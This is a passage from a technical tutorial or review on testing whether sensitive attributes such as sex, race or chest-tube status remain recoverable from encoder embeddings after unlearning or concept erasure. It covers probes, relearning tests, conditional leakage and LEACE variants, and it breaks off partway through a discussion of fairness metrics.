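The small network recovered race from all six encoders. A linear probe alone would have missed it in BioViL and BioViL-T, and nearest neighbours alone would have suggested that five of the six contain almost no information about race. The linear probe did slightly better than the network on CXR-CLIP, so both are worth running.

The contrast can be sharper when a method has modified the embedding. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier while sorting the entries of its embedding into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space". An entry goes into the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same task label than among people in the same protected group, and into the Sensitive Space otherwise. The task classifier uses only the Fair Space. Training also penalises statistical dependence between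 the Fair Space and the protected attribute, without reversing any alignment loss.

Shkabrii and colleagues then froze the model and trained two probes on the Fair Space, a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage for the full embedding after ordinary training, then for the Fair Space.

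| Data | Attribute | Guessing | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (personal and income data) | Gender | 50 | 71.7 → 60.5 | 79.1 → 78.5 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | Race | 33 | 69.4 → 48.9 | 68.2 → 60.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending data) | Gender and age group | 25 | 45.1 → 25.3 | 48.5 → 35.2 |

On COMPAS, the linear probe's accuracy fell to chance, while the network still did clearly better. The gap was widest in a version built on frozen CLIP features of celebrity photographs. There, the linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from about 98% to between 50% and 64%, depending on the task, but the network's was 89% to 97%.

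This happened even though the penalty was supposed to cover nonlinear dependence. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which in the form chosen here is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are completely independent. Training evidently did not bring it to zero. Shkabrii and colleagues say that their method reduces the dependence but does not remove the attribute entirely. An adversarial method in the same comparison did worse on the Adult data. A linear probe predicted gender from its embeddings with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% after ordinary training.

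### Layers before the shared space

CLIP's image encoder ends with a projection into the embedding space that images share with text. Someone who receives only embeddings can probe only the output of that projection, while someone who has the encoder's weights and some images can probe any layer. The projection computes the final embedding from the output of the layer below it, so that output contains at least as much information about sex as the embedding does.

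*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a study of shortcuts in MedCLIP, uses a convenient design with a linear probe after each of the 16 building blocks of the frozen image encoder and one more on the final averaged output. Each block's probe averages the block's output over image positions, then applies a single linear layer. All 17 probes train in one run on the sum of their losses, but they share no weights, so each learns as it would if trained alone.

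Sex can be recovered from the early layers of almost any encoder because it is visible in the photograph. A high score at an early layer is therefore best compared with the score at the same layer of the original encoder, and doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. If the two encoders' scores differ only at the projection, unlearning has produced something close to a removable filter.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) pairs a linear probe with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. Comparing the original and unlearned models this way at each layer identifies the layers that changed most. The comparison does not show whether those changes affected the attribute, so it can help choose which layers to probe but cannot replace the probes.

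### Brief retraining

The last test measures how quickly the encoder relearns the attribute. The developer fine-tunes the unlearned encoder on a few captions that name people's sex, using the normal alignment loss, and every few steps repeats the zero-shot test on other people. An encoder that has lost the association should take about as long to learn it as one that never had it.

Yong and colleagues ran this comparison on image classifiers. They retrained each model on five images of the removed class and counted how many passes it took to recognise at least 90% of that class's test images.

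| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

Before retraining, all four unlearned models recognised essentially none of the removed class. During retraining, the SSD and POUR-D models relearned the class sooner than the networks that had never seen it, and with less damage to the other classes. Each method had only three runs, but the ranges do not overlap.

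SCRUB, Kurmanji and colleagues' method, is the closest of the four to gradient ascent, because it trains the model to move away from its original outputs on the forget set. Its fast recovery is hard to interpret because the model had 0% accuracy on everything else, so it was probably assigning nearly every image to the removed class. The equivalent for sex would be an encoder that labels everyone a woman, so the retraining test should use balanced accuracy.

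Amnesiac's failure to recover the removed class does not prove forgetting either. Its representation of that class scored 0.09 for similarity to the retrained networks, on a scale where 1 means the images are arranged identically. Another retrained network, held out as a check, scored 0.80, so something other than clean forgetting had happened to the Amnesiac network.

Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure because forgotten classes are so easy to retrieve. This is a fair objection to a raw count of passes, but it is weaker when the developer compares the count with that of a reference model, which also benefits from general visual features.

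When the attribute is sex, the main difficulty is getting a reference model. Guo and colleagues define the target of attribute unlearning as a model that learned from features without the attribute, but no such model is available for photographs of people. The practical substitute is an encoder trained on captions that do not reveal sex. A developer could train a small one and run the whole experiment at that scale, but a large encoder might behave differently. There seems to be no published relearning test of an image-text encoder after sign reversal. The closest is Mandal and Gottwald's test on image generators.

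Two variations deal with weaker forms of recovery:

- *Accidental return.* The test battery in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* includes retraining only the final layer, on retained classes, and checking whether the forgotten class reappears. With CLIP, one could retrain the projection on captions about clothes and activities, then repeat the similarity test. Image generators give some reason for concern, since Gao and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images brought erased content back.
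- *Recovery without data.* *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe accuracy, which requires real labelled images, separately from what an attacker can recover with only the released model and synthetic inputs. An encoder could do badly on one measure and well on the other.

### Conditions for a credible result

Small choices in the set-up can produce a pass or a failure on their own. Five precautions remove most of the risk:

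- *Split by person.* If photographs of the same woman are in both the training and test data, the probe can recognise her and recall her label. Sourget and colleagues kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same part of the data for this reason. It is also best to use people whose images the encoder never trained on. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a linear probe recognised a class better in a network that had never seen it (85.2%) than in the original (75.0%). Perhaps the original had memorised the images on which the probe trained, which made them a poor guide to new ones.
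- *Train the probe after unlearning.* An old probe may fail merely because the embeddings have moved. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the classifiers used in training were guessing while newly trained ones still recovered race.
- *Tune it as hard as on the original encoder.* If unlearning has only shrunk the gap between groups, a probe needs larger weights to find it, so settings that penalise large weights may work before unlearning and fail afterwards. Sourget and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of neighbours and the size of the hidden layer on separate validation data. Rescaling each entry of the embedding to the same spread also helps. The tuned probe should succeed on the original encoder, since otherwise its failure on the new one means nothing.
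- *Use a second dataset.* The zero-shot results for dogs differed widely between CIFAR-10 and STL-10. A new probe should be trained and tested within each dataset, because a probe carried over from one to the other may fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning.
- *Give the majority-class baseline.* If 80% of the patients are men, always answering "man" is right 80% of the time, and a probe with 82% accuracy has learned little. Balanced accuracy puts guessing back at 50%. If the attribute also goes along with the diagnosis, the baseline has to take the diagnosis into account, which requires conditional tests.

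### Why a probe gives only a lower bound

The accuracy of a probe is the accuracy of one classifier. If A(f) is the accuracy of a classifier f on the whole population, then

max over all f of A(f) ≥ A(probe)

If a probe predicts the attribute correctly 70% of the time, someone can recover it at least that well, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much training data, did not recover it.

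An embedding can contain a sensitive attribute even when a trained classifier fails to recover it. As an extreme case, suppose that among 20 entries of an embedding, the number of positive ones is even for every woman and odd for every man. Anyone who knows this rule can determine sex without error. But if the signs are otherwise random, any 19 of the entries contain no information about sex, and a small network trained on a few thousand people would almost certainly do no better than chance. Unlearning is unlikely to produce exactly this pattern, but training against a fixed type of classifier does reward patterns that this type cannot detect.

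The same reasoning works in bits, which also take the probe's confidence into account:

information about the attribute ≥ H − (average log loss of the probe)

H is the uncertainty about a person's sex before seeing the embedding, which is 1 bit when half the people are women. If the probe's average log loss on new people is 0.9 bits, the embedding carries at least 0.1 bits of information about sex. An overconfident probe can have a loss above 1 bit, and the formula then gives no useful bound.

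More probes and more data can only raise the bound. A simple check is to train the probe on data from a quarter, then half, then all of the available people. If accuracy is still rising when the probe uses everyone's data, an attacker with a larger dataset will do better than the probe did.

### How small a leak the test can detect

Suppose that the test set has 500 women and 500 men, with one photograph each, and the probe is guessing. The standard error of its accuracy is

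√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) = 0.0158

so 95% of such tests give a result within 1.96 × 1.58, or about 3.1, percentage points of 50%. Anything from 46.9% to 53.1% is compatible with guessing. For AUROC, the corresponding range is 0.464 to 0.536.

Those results are also compatible with a small leak. If the probe's true accuracy were 53%, slightly more than half of such tests would give a result inside the range and miss the leak. A test with 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a leak if the true accuracy is about 54.4%. Detecting a true accuracy of 51% with the same probability would take about 19,600 people. A result of exactly 50% therefore supports the claim that this probe is probably right less than 53.1% of the time, but it doesn't establish that the attribute is gone.

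An attacker can combine several weak predictions about the same patient into a more accurate one. Suppose the attacker has 25 X-rays of the patient and a probe that is right 55% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is right 69% of the time. In practice, errors on the same patient tend to be correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

A leak may also affect only a few people. Suppose the embeddings of 20 people out of 1,000 reveal their sex with certainty and the rest reveal nothing. The probe's expected accuracy is 51%, well within the range for guessing, yet those 20 people have no protection. Checking the probe's most confident 2% of predictions could expose the leak, since the chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in a million. The developer should choose that percentage before looking at the results.

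Two common mistakes make a test look more precise than it is. The first is to count photographs of the same person as independent cases. If the 1,000 photographs show only 200 people, and the probe gets all five pictures of each person right or all five wrong, the test has only 200 independent cases and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 6.9 points. The second is to try many probes on the test set and pick one. With 20 independent probes that are guessing, there is a 40% chance that at least one exceeds 53.1%. Choosing the probe on validation data and using the test set once avoids the second mistake.

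### An encoder that passes one test and fails the next

Suppose a developer uses sign reversal to remove sex from an image-text encoder, then tests it on single photographs of 1,000 new people, half of them women. The developer also has a reference encoder trained on captions that do not reveal sex. The figures below are invented and, except in the last row, show the percentage of people whose sex the test identified correctly.

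| Test | Original | After unlearning | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, wording used in unlearning | 96.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Zero-shot, most revealing of ten new wordings | 97.0 | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.5 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Linear probe | 97.8 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Small network | 98.0 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| Small network, second dataset | 96.5 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| Retraining steps to reach 90% zero-shot | – | 30–45 | 210–260 |

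After unlearning, the small network still identifies the sex of 92.6% of people, only 5.4 points less than before. The linear probe and zero-shot results make unlearning look more effective than it was. The linear probe's 95% interval is 68.6% to 74.2%, and its lead over guessing fell from 47.8 points to 21.4, which on its own might suggest that unlearning removed about half of the information. Both zero-shot results are between 46.9% and 53.1%, so a developer who relied on them alone would wrongly conclude that the encoder no longer contained information about sex.

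The network's score is also within sampling error of its score on the reference, which might satisfy a developer who only wanted to undo what the captions had taught. But in the retraining test, the unlearned encoder matches photographs with "a woman" and "a man" again after 30 to 45 steps, while the reference needs more than 200, so part of the old association has survived.

This encoder could suit a photo search that should not respond to words for a person's sex, as long as nobody retrains it. A hospital should not share the encoder's embeddings on the assumption that they hide patients' sex.

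## Testing when the attribute is correlated with the task

The tests described so far count any better-than-guessing prediction of the attribute as leakage. That standard is too strict if the attribute is correlated with a task that recipients are allowed to perform. In the Dunedin X-rays, for example, a diagnosis of pneumothorax already makes a chest tube much more likely.

The same tests can also be too lenient. An embedding may pass when tested across all patients and still reveal which patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube. A better test measures how much more accurately the tube can be predicted from the diagnosis and embedding together than from the diagnosis alone.

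### What the diagnosis gives away

The 19,237 Dunedin X-rays fall into four groups:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

A tube appears in 39% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and in 1.1% of the others. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to guess whether a tube is present, without seeing an embedding. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call such guessing imputation, the statistical term for filling in missing data from known correlations. They found that many published attacks on trained models did no better than imputation.

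How much attackers can impute depends on what they already know. In one test, Jayaraman and Evans tried to pick out Hispanic patients from Texas hospital records. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records to learn from, 62% of the top 100 guesses were right without the model and 64% with full access to it. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%, so the attacker had learned the correlations from the model. This matters less for chest tubes, since any doctor already knows what they are for.

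He and colleagues calculate the highest AUROC that the diagnosis alone allows. Let π₁ be the share of X-rays with a tube that show a pneumothorax, π₀ the same share among X-rays without a tube, and β = π₁ − π₀. Take one X-ray with a tube and one without, and guess that the tube belongs to the one with a pneumothorax. If both have the same diagnosis, toss a coin. The chance of being right is

π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + β/2

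If β is negative, the opposite guess works better, so in general

highest AUROC from the task label = ½ + |β|/2

In Dunedin, π₁ is about 0.88 and π₀ about 0.11. This makes β about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886.

If the embedding reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can beat this ceiling. Between X-rays with the same diagnosis, the attacker can only guess. Between X-rays with different diagnoses, the best strategy is to rank the one with pneumothorax higher, as the diagnosis-only guess already does. A score above the ceiling therefore proves that the embedding reveals something more about the tube. The attack on the unmodified embeddings scored 0.934, so they clearly revealed more than the diagnosis.

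An AUROC below the ceiling does not prove that the information about tubes has been removed. About 80% of the pairs that make up the AUROC compare X-rays with different diagnoses, so an attacker who ranks these pairs badly can score below the ceiling even while recognising tubes well among patients with the same diagnosis.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, use a comparison of this kind to test a system that transmits embeddings of faces so that a receiver can detect smiles but not sex. Guessing sex from the smile label alone gives an accuracy of at most 0.580. A neural network attacking their embeddings reached 0.548, and they conclude that the embedding reveals no more about sex than the smile prediction does. But the attack reached only 0.569 on an encoder with no privacy protection, which is also below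 0.580. An encoder trained to detect smiles may keep little information about sex, but this comparison can't establish that. The attack did reach 0.706 on a comparison system that used a gradient reversal layer, so that system's embeddings revealed more about sex than the smile label does.

### Which inferences to permit

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, argue that any useful representation must reveal at least what its task label reveals. They call this fundamental leakage and stress that it can still be harmful. If a hospital considers it unacceptable for a recipient to infer a 39% chance of a tube, the hospital would have to withhold the diagnosis, because a better eraser wouldn't prevent that inference.

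Stadler and colleagues prove that an embedding that helps predict a task label, such as a diagnosis, must also reveal something beyond that label whenever the input leaves the label uncertain, as a hard-to-read X-ray does. If the embedding makes guesses of the label more accurate by some factor, an attacker who already knows the label can guess some other attribute more accurately by at least the same factor. The theorem does not specify this other attribute, which may be harmless. A hospital can still try to protect a particular attribute it names in advance, such as the tube.

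### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Conditional leakage is whatever the embedding reveals about the attribute among people with the same task label. To measure it, He and colleagues compute one AUROC for X-rays with a pneumothorax and another for X-rays without, then average them:

conditional AUROC = v₁ AUROC₁ + v₀ AUROC₀

Each weight is proportional to the number of pairs in that group, where a pair is one X-ray with a tube and one without. If the embedding gives no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives, both AUROCs are 0.5, however strongly tube and diagnosis are correlated.

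The attacker in this test receives the true diagnosis along with the embedding. This assumption is cautious but realistic, because a hospital may well send both so that recipients can train their own classifiers.

Knowing the diagnosis can make it much easier to tell from the embedding whether a patient has a tube. Suppose that half of all patients have a pneumothorax and half have a tube, independently of each other. Suppose also that the embedding is a single number, the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the patient has exactly one of them and 0 otherwise.

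| Pneumothorax | Chest tube | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

Suppose half the patients with an embedding of 1 have a tube, and so do half of those with an embedding of 0. No classifier can then predict the tube from the embedding alone better than chance, so an ordinary test would give 0.5. A conditional test would give 1, because the embedding and the diagnosis together determine whether a patient has a tube. An embedding of 1 means a tube in patients without a pneumothorax, and an embedding of 0 means a tube in patients with a pneumothorax.

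### Why a useful embedding can't satisfy both tests

In the exclusive-or example, tube and diagnosis are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, a useful embedding cannot pass both tests perfectly, as He and colleagues prove. The linear version of their proof takes a few lines.

Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages g₁ on X-rays that show one and g₀ on those that don't, whether or not there is a tube. On average, then, the score reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Its averages for the two tube groups are

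with a tube: g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀)

without a tube: g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀)

and they differ by β(g₁ − g₀). LEACE makes the two averages equal for every linear score. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, which means that the score does not distinguish the diagnoses on average. Any linear score that is still useful after LEACE must therefore treat patients with and without tubes differently within at least one diagnosis.

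A two-number embedding shows how this happens. Suppose the first number is 1 for a pneumothorax, the second is 1 for a tube, and the four groups are as common as in Dunedin. LEACE deletes the direction in which the average embeddings with and without a tube differ, which is (0.77, 1). This leaves the first number minus 0.77 times the second.

| X-ray shows | Embedding | Left after LEACE | Left if only the second number is deleted |
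|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tube only | (0, 1) | −0.77 | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.23 | 1 |

After LEACE, X-rays with and without tubes both average 0.11, so the ordinary linear test doesn't detect the tube. But the tube is still detectable among patients with a pneumothorax, where those with a tube are at 0.23 and those without are at 1. LEACE also makes the diagnosis less clear, because a treated pneumothorax at 0.23 is now close to a healthy patient at 0, and in real, noisy embeddings the two would often be confused. Deleting the second number instead keeps the diagnosis intact and makes the tube undetectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The tube groups then average 0.88 and 0.11, so this version fails the ordinary test, but only because the diagnosis is correlated with the tube.

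The same argument applies to nonlinear scores and to any method of producing the embedding, including sign reversal. The calculation still works if we replace each average with the probability that a score falls within a given range, whatever the range. So if an embedding is completely independent of the tube, any score computed from it that has no conditional leakage must have the same distribution for both diagnoses and therefore cannot distinguish them.

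Researchers on fair decisions already knew this result in another form. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists the only two exceptions for a yes-or-no outcome: the outcome is equally common in both groups, or the predictor is useless. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) gives a proof that also averages over the two outcomes. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) notes that in the extreme case where the attribute determines the task label, an embedding with no information about the attribute has none about the label either.

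### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues turn the better choice in the example into a method, task-conditional LEACE:

1. Among X-rays with a pneumothorax, find the difference between the average embeddings with and without a tube.
2. Do the same among X-rays without a pneumothorax.
3. Delete both differences with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings, as LEACE does for its single difference.

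Task-conditional LEACE gives the hospital one fixed formula to apply to every embedding. Fitting the formula requires labels for both tube and diagnosis, but applying it to a new X-ray does not. Eid and colleagues also erase the attribute within each task label, but they fit a separate LEACE projection for each label, so their receiver must predict the label before choosing a projection. They also refit the projections while training the encoder, whereas task-conditional LEACE works on finished embeddings.

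Task-conditional LEACE guarantees equal averages within each diagnosis, with the same limits as LEACE's own guarantee.

### Results on the Dunedin X-rays

He and colleagues divided the patients into five parts and tested on each in turn. They fitted the erasers on some of the remaining patients and trained the attackers on others. For each test they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and used whichever did better on validation data. They fixed their hypotheses and criteria for success before the main experiment, although they had already explored these X-rays.

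The main results are for the radiology encoder RAD-DINO. All figures are AUROCs.

| | Unmodified | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, ordinary attack | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional attack, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

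LEACE passes two common tests. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must by construction. On new patients, the ordinary attack scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886. A hospital could easily conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

The conditional attack scored 0.771, compared with 0.5 for guessing. To estimate how high the score could get by chance, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis and repeated the attack, which gave a limit of 0.578. The 95% interval for the real score, 0.744 to 0.797, is far above this limit, so the embeddings still revealed treatment history among patients with the same diagnosis.

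LEACE also made the linear diagnosis much worse, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between X-rays with a tube and X-rays without one. The table below shows how well the linear probe separated each kind of pneumothorax from X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

| | Unmodified | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
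| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

Treated cases are normally easier to classify because the classifier can use the chest drain as a shortcut. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. LEACE reversed this pattern, as expected from the two-number example. Task-conditional LEACE restored most of the accuracy for both treated and untreated patients, so its advantage does not come only from letting the classifier keep the shortcut.

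Task-conditional LEACE appears to protect less well than the other method under the ordinary attack, which scores 0.857 against 0.804. The two methods are practically equal under the conditional attack. The 0.053 difference in the ordinary attack is consistent with task-conditional LEACE keeping the link between tube and diagnosis, which recipients may use anyway. However, the conditional attack's score of 0.767 is still far above 0.5, so a hospital that needs to hide treatment history should not rely on either method.

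A small neural network lost little accuracy on pneumothorax with either eraser, so LEACE had hidden the diagnosis from linear classifiers more than it had removed it. Recipients who can train a neural network therefore gain less from switching to the task-conditional version.

Two other encoders, DINOv2 (trained on general images) and BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images with text), gave similar results. After LEACE, the conditional attack scored 0.671 on DINOv2 and 0.648 on BiomedCLIP. These scores are too low because the validation data had so few cases with a tube but no pneumothorax that the rule for choosing between attackers sometimes picked the weaker one. The neural network attacker alone scored 0.723 on DINOv2 and 0.731 on BiomedCLIP.

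Some of the remaining linear leakage came from applying the erasers to new patients. In an exploratory analysis, He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the same embeddings that they released. With LEACE, a logistic regression still scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. With task-conditional LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The neural network's conditional score fell from 0.740 to 0.655, so most of the leakage that remained after task-conditional LEACE was nonlinear.

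### A correction that adds information

Another popular correction, post-hoc orthogonalization, increased conditional leakage. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, use linear regression to predict each embedding from the patient's protected attributes and keep only the part the regression does not explain. In their tests, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and they concluded that predicting protected attributes from the corrected embeddings was infeasible.

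He and colleagues applied this correction to the chest tube and attacked the result with a neural network that knew the diagnosis:

| Encoder | Conditional AUROC, unmodified | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

For a single attribute with two values, the correction shifts the embeddings of all patients with tubes by the same amount relative to those of patients without. Because most patients with tubes also have a pneumothorax, much of this shift is away from pneumothorax. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the embeddings of those with tubes then look less like pneumothorax than the embeddings of those without, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect the difference. The correction also requires the true tube status of every patient whose embedding the hospital releases, so it can mark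 patients whose tubes had barely affected their original embeddings.

### Faces with weaker correlations

The X-rays provide only one pair of task and attribute, and the two are unusually strongly correlated. He and colleagues therefore also tested LEACE on CelebA, where each face has 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose 100 pairs in advance, using one label as the task and another as the attribute, and kept the 85 that had enough images in all four groups. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, and smiling and high cheekbones had the highest. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

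The table gives the lowest and highest of the four encoders' average AUROCs for the attribute after LEACE.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear attacker, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Conditional attack, new people | 0.860–0.900 |

On these faces, replacing a linear attacker with a neural network mattered far more than adding the task label. The ordinary and conditional scores differed by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations. For a weakly correlated attribute, an ordinary test with a good neural network is usually enough, though the exclusive-or example shows that it can fail.

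Task-conditional LEACE also helped less here. For the most correlated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that came from comparing the two attribute groups. For the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not meet the preset criterion after He and colleagues corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

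They could also predict the cost of LEACE before applying it. Assume that the task scores have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every group, and let Δ be the gap between the average scores for the two task labels, measured in standard deviations. If β is positive, comparisons between people with both the task label and the attribute and people with neither are the ones that suffer. Their AUROC changes from

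Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.77, it falls from 0.92 to 0.63. A fuller version of the formula, which allows a different Δ for each attribute group, predicted the loss from such comparisons between groups on CelebA with an average error of about 0.003. On the X-rays it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

### Enough reliable labels in every group

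A conditional test needs people with and without the attribute for each task label, and the rarest combination limits its precision. Each test part of the Dunedin data had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. If the X-rays were independent and the attacker were guessing, the AUROC for patients without a pneumothorax could range from about 0.40 to 0.60 in a single part. Pooling all five parts narrows this to about 0.46 to 0.54. These few X-rays strongly affect the conditional AUROC, because pairs without a pneumothorax carry just over half its weight. The average can hide a serious leak in one diagnosis, so it is best to report the AUROC for each diagnosis as well.

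Labelling errors are another danger. In the public NIH chest X-ray collection, human annotators labelled the drains in pneumothorax cases, but a classifier labelled the rest. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked at five of the X-rays and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. In their test data, the classifier marked 46% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax as showing a drain, compared with 1.1% in the Dunedin data, where experts outlined the drains by hand. The hospitals may treat very different patients, but a gap this large is suspicious. With labels like the classifier's, a low conditional AUROC might mean only that the labels are wrong.

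The ceiling also has to come from the right population, because the share of pneumothorax cases with tubes varies. It is 39% in the Dunedin data but 80% in the cases that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that an embedding with no conditional leakage will still have none if only the mix of diagnoses within each tube group changes and each kind of X-ray still looks the same. An embedding that is independent of the tube overall may not remain independent after such a change.

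### What carries over to sign reversal

He and colleagues tested projections of embeddings from frozen encoders. For CLIP and BiomedCLIP, they used the output just before the projection into the space shared with text. They did not test an encoder after sign reversal, so we can't tell from their figures how much such an encoder would leak or how much accuracy it would lose.

The mathematical results do apply more generally. The ceiling depends only on how often the tube and the diagnosis occur together, so it is 0.886 for any encoder tested on the Dunedin X-rays. The linear argument applies to any embedding with equal group averages, and the independence result applies to any method that makes an embedding independent of the attribute. Sign reversal guarantees neither equal averages nor independence, so it could leave the tube detectable both across all patients and among those with the same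 diagnosis.

Experiments by Parikh and colleagues show a similar conflict when training changes the encoder itself. They trained encoders on tables of personal data, including Dutch census data, to match the distribution of representations across both protected groups, either overall or among people with the same task label. They then measured how well new probes could detect the protected attribute.

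| Training | Probe score, everyone | Probe score, same task label | Task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same distribution overall | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Same distribution for each task label | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The overall target brought the ordinary probe close to chance, but among people with the same task label the attribute was as easy to predict as before. Conditional leakage rose on data about crime and credit, though it fell from 0.99 to 0.85 on the Adult income data. The method used here, training with a normalising flow, is very different from reversing CLIP's loss, but the results cast doubt on whether retraining an encoder avoids the problem.

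The correlation also affects when to stop sign reversal. For sex, training could reasonably stop once women and men had the same average difference in similarity between the two texts. With chest tubes, the same rule would train for too long. Suppose an X-ray's similarity to "a chest tube" minus its similarity to "no chest tube" has become 1 for every pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for patients without. The rule would continue training, although the score no longer contains any information beyond the diagnosis.

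A better rule would compare the averages separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax, and stop when both gaps have closed. The gaps may not close at the same time. Filling each batch with X-rays that share a diagnosis might help, since a pneumothorax could no longer be a clue that a tube is present. No published experiment seems to have tried either idea with a reversed alignment loss.

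## Whether removing the attribute makes decisions fairer

Many developers want to remove an attribute in the hope that decisions based on the embedding will then treat groups equally. They can't check this with probes, because measuring fairness requires a classifier's decisions, the correct answers and each person's group.

### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a classifier flags some patients as ill. Three measures are common:

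- *Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity: the classifier flags the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*, or equalised odds: it misses the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones.
- *Worst-group accuracy*: its accuracy in the group where it does worst. Making the classifier worse for everyone else can't improve this number, although it can close a gap.

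In this example, 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are ill. Embedding A is a single number, 1 or 0, and the classifier flags everyone with a 1. Embedding B has two numbers. The classifier uses the first and ignores the second, which encodes the patient's sex.

| | A, women | A, men | B, women | B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 20 | 35 | 18 | 45 |
| Ill, missed | 0 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Healthy, flagged | 15 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
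| Healthy, not flagged | 65 | 50 | 72 | 45 |
| Share flagged | 35% | 35% | 26% | 50% |
| Share of ill patients missed | 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

Sex cannot be inferred from embedding A, because 35 people of each sex have a 1, yet the classifier misses 30% of ill men and no ill women. Embedding B reveals everyone's sex, but the error rates are equal for men and women. B also has higher worst-group accuracy, at 90% compared with 85% for A. The gap is larger if the groups combine sex with diagnosis, because A's worst group is then ill men, at 70%.

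The errors under A are as low as they can be. If a classifier flags a share s of a group in which a share π is ill, it must be wrong about at least |s − π| of that group. When s is the same for both groups, the two error rates therefore satisfy

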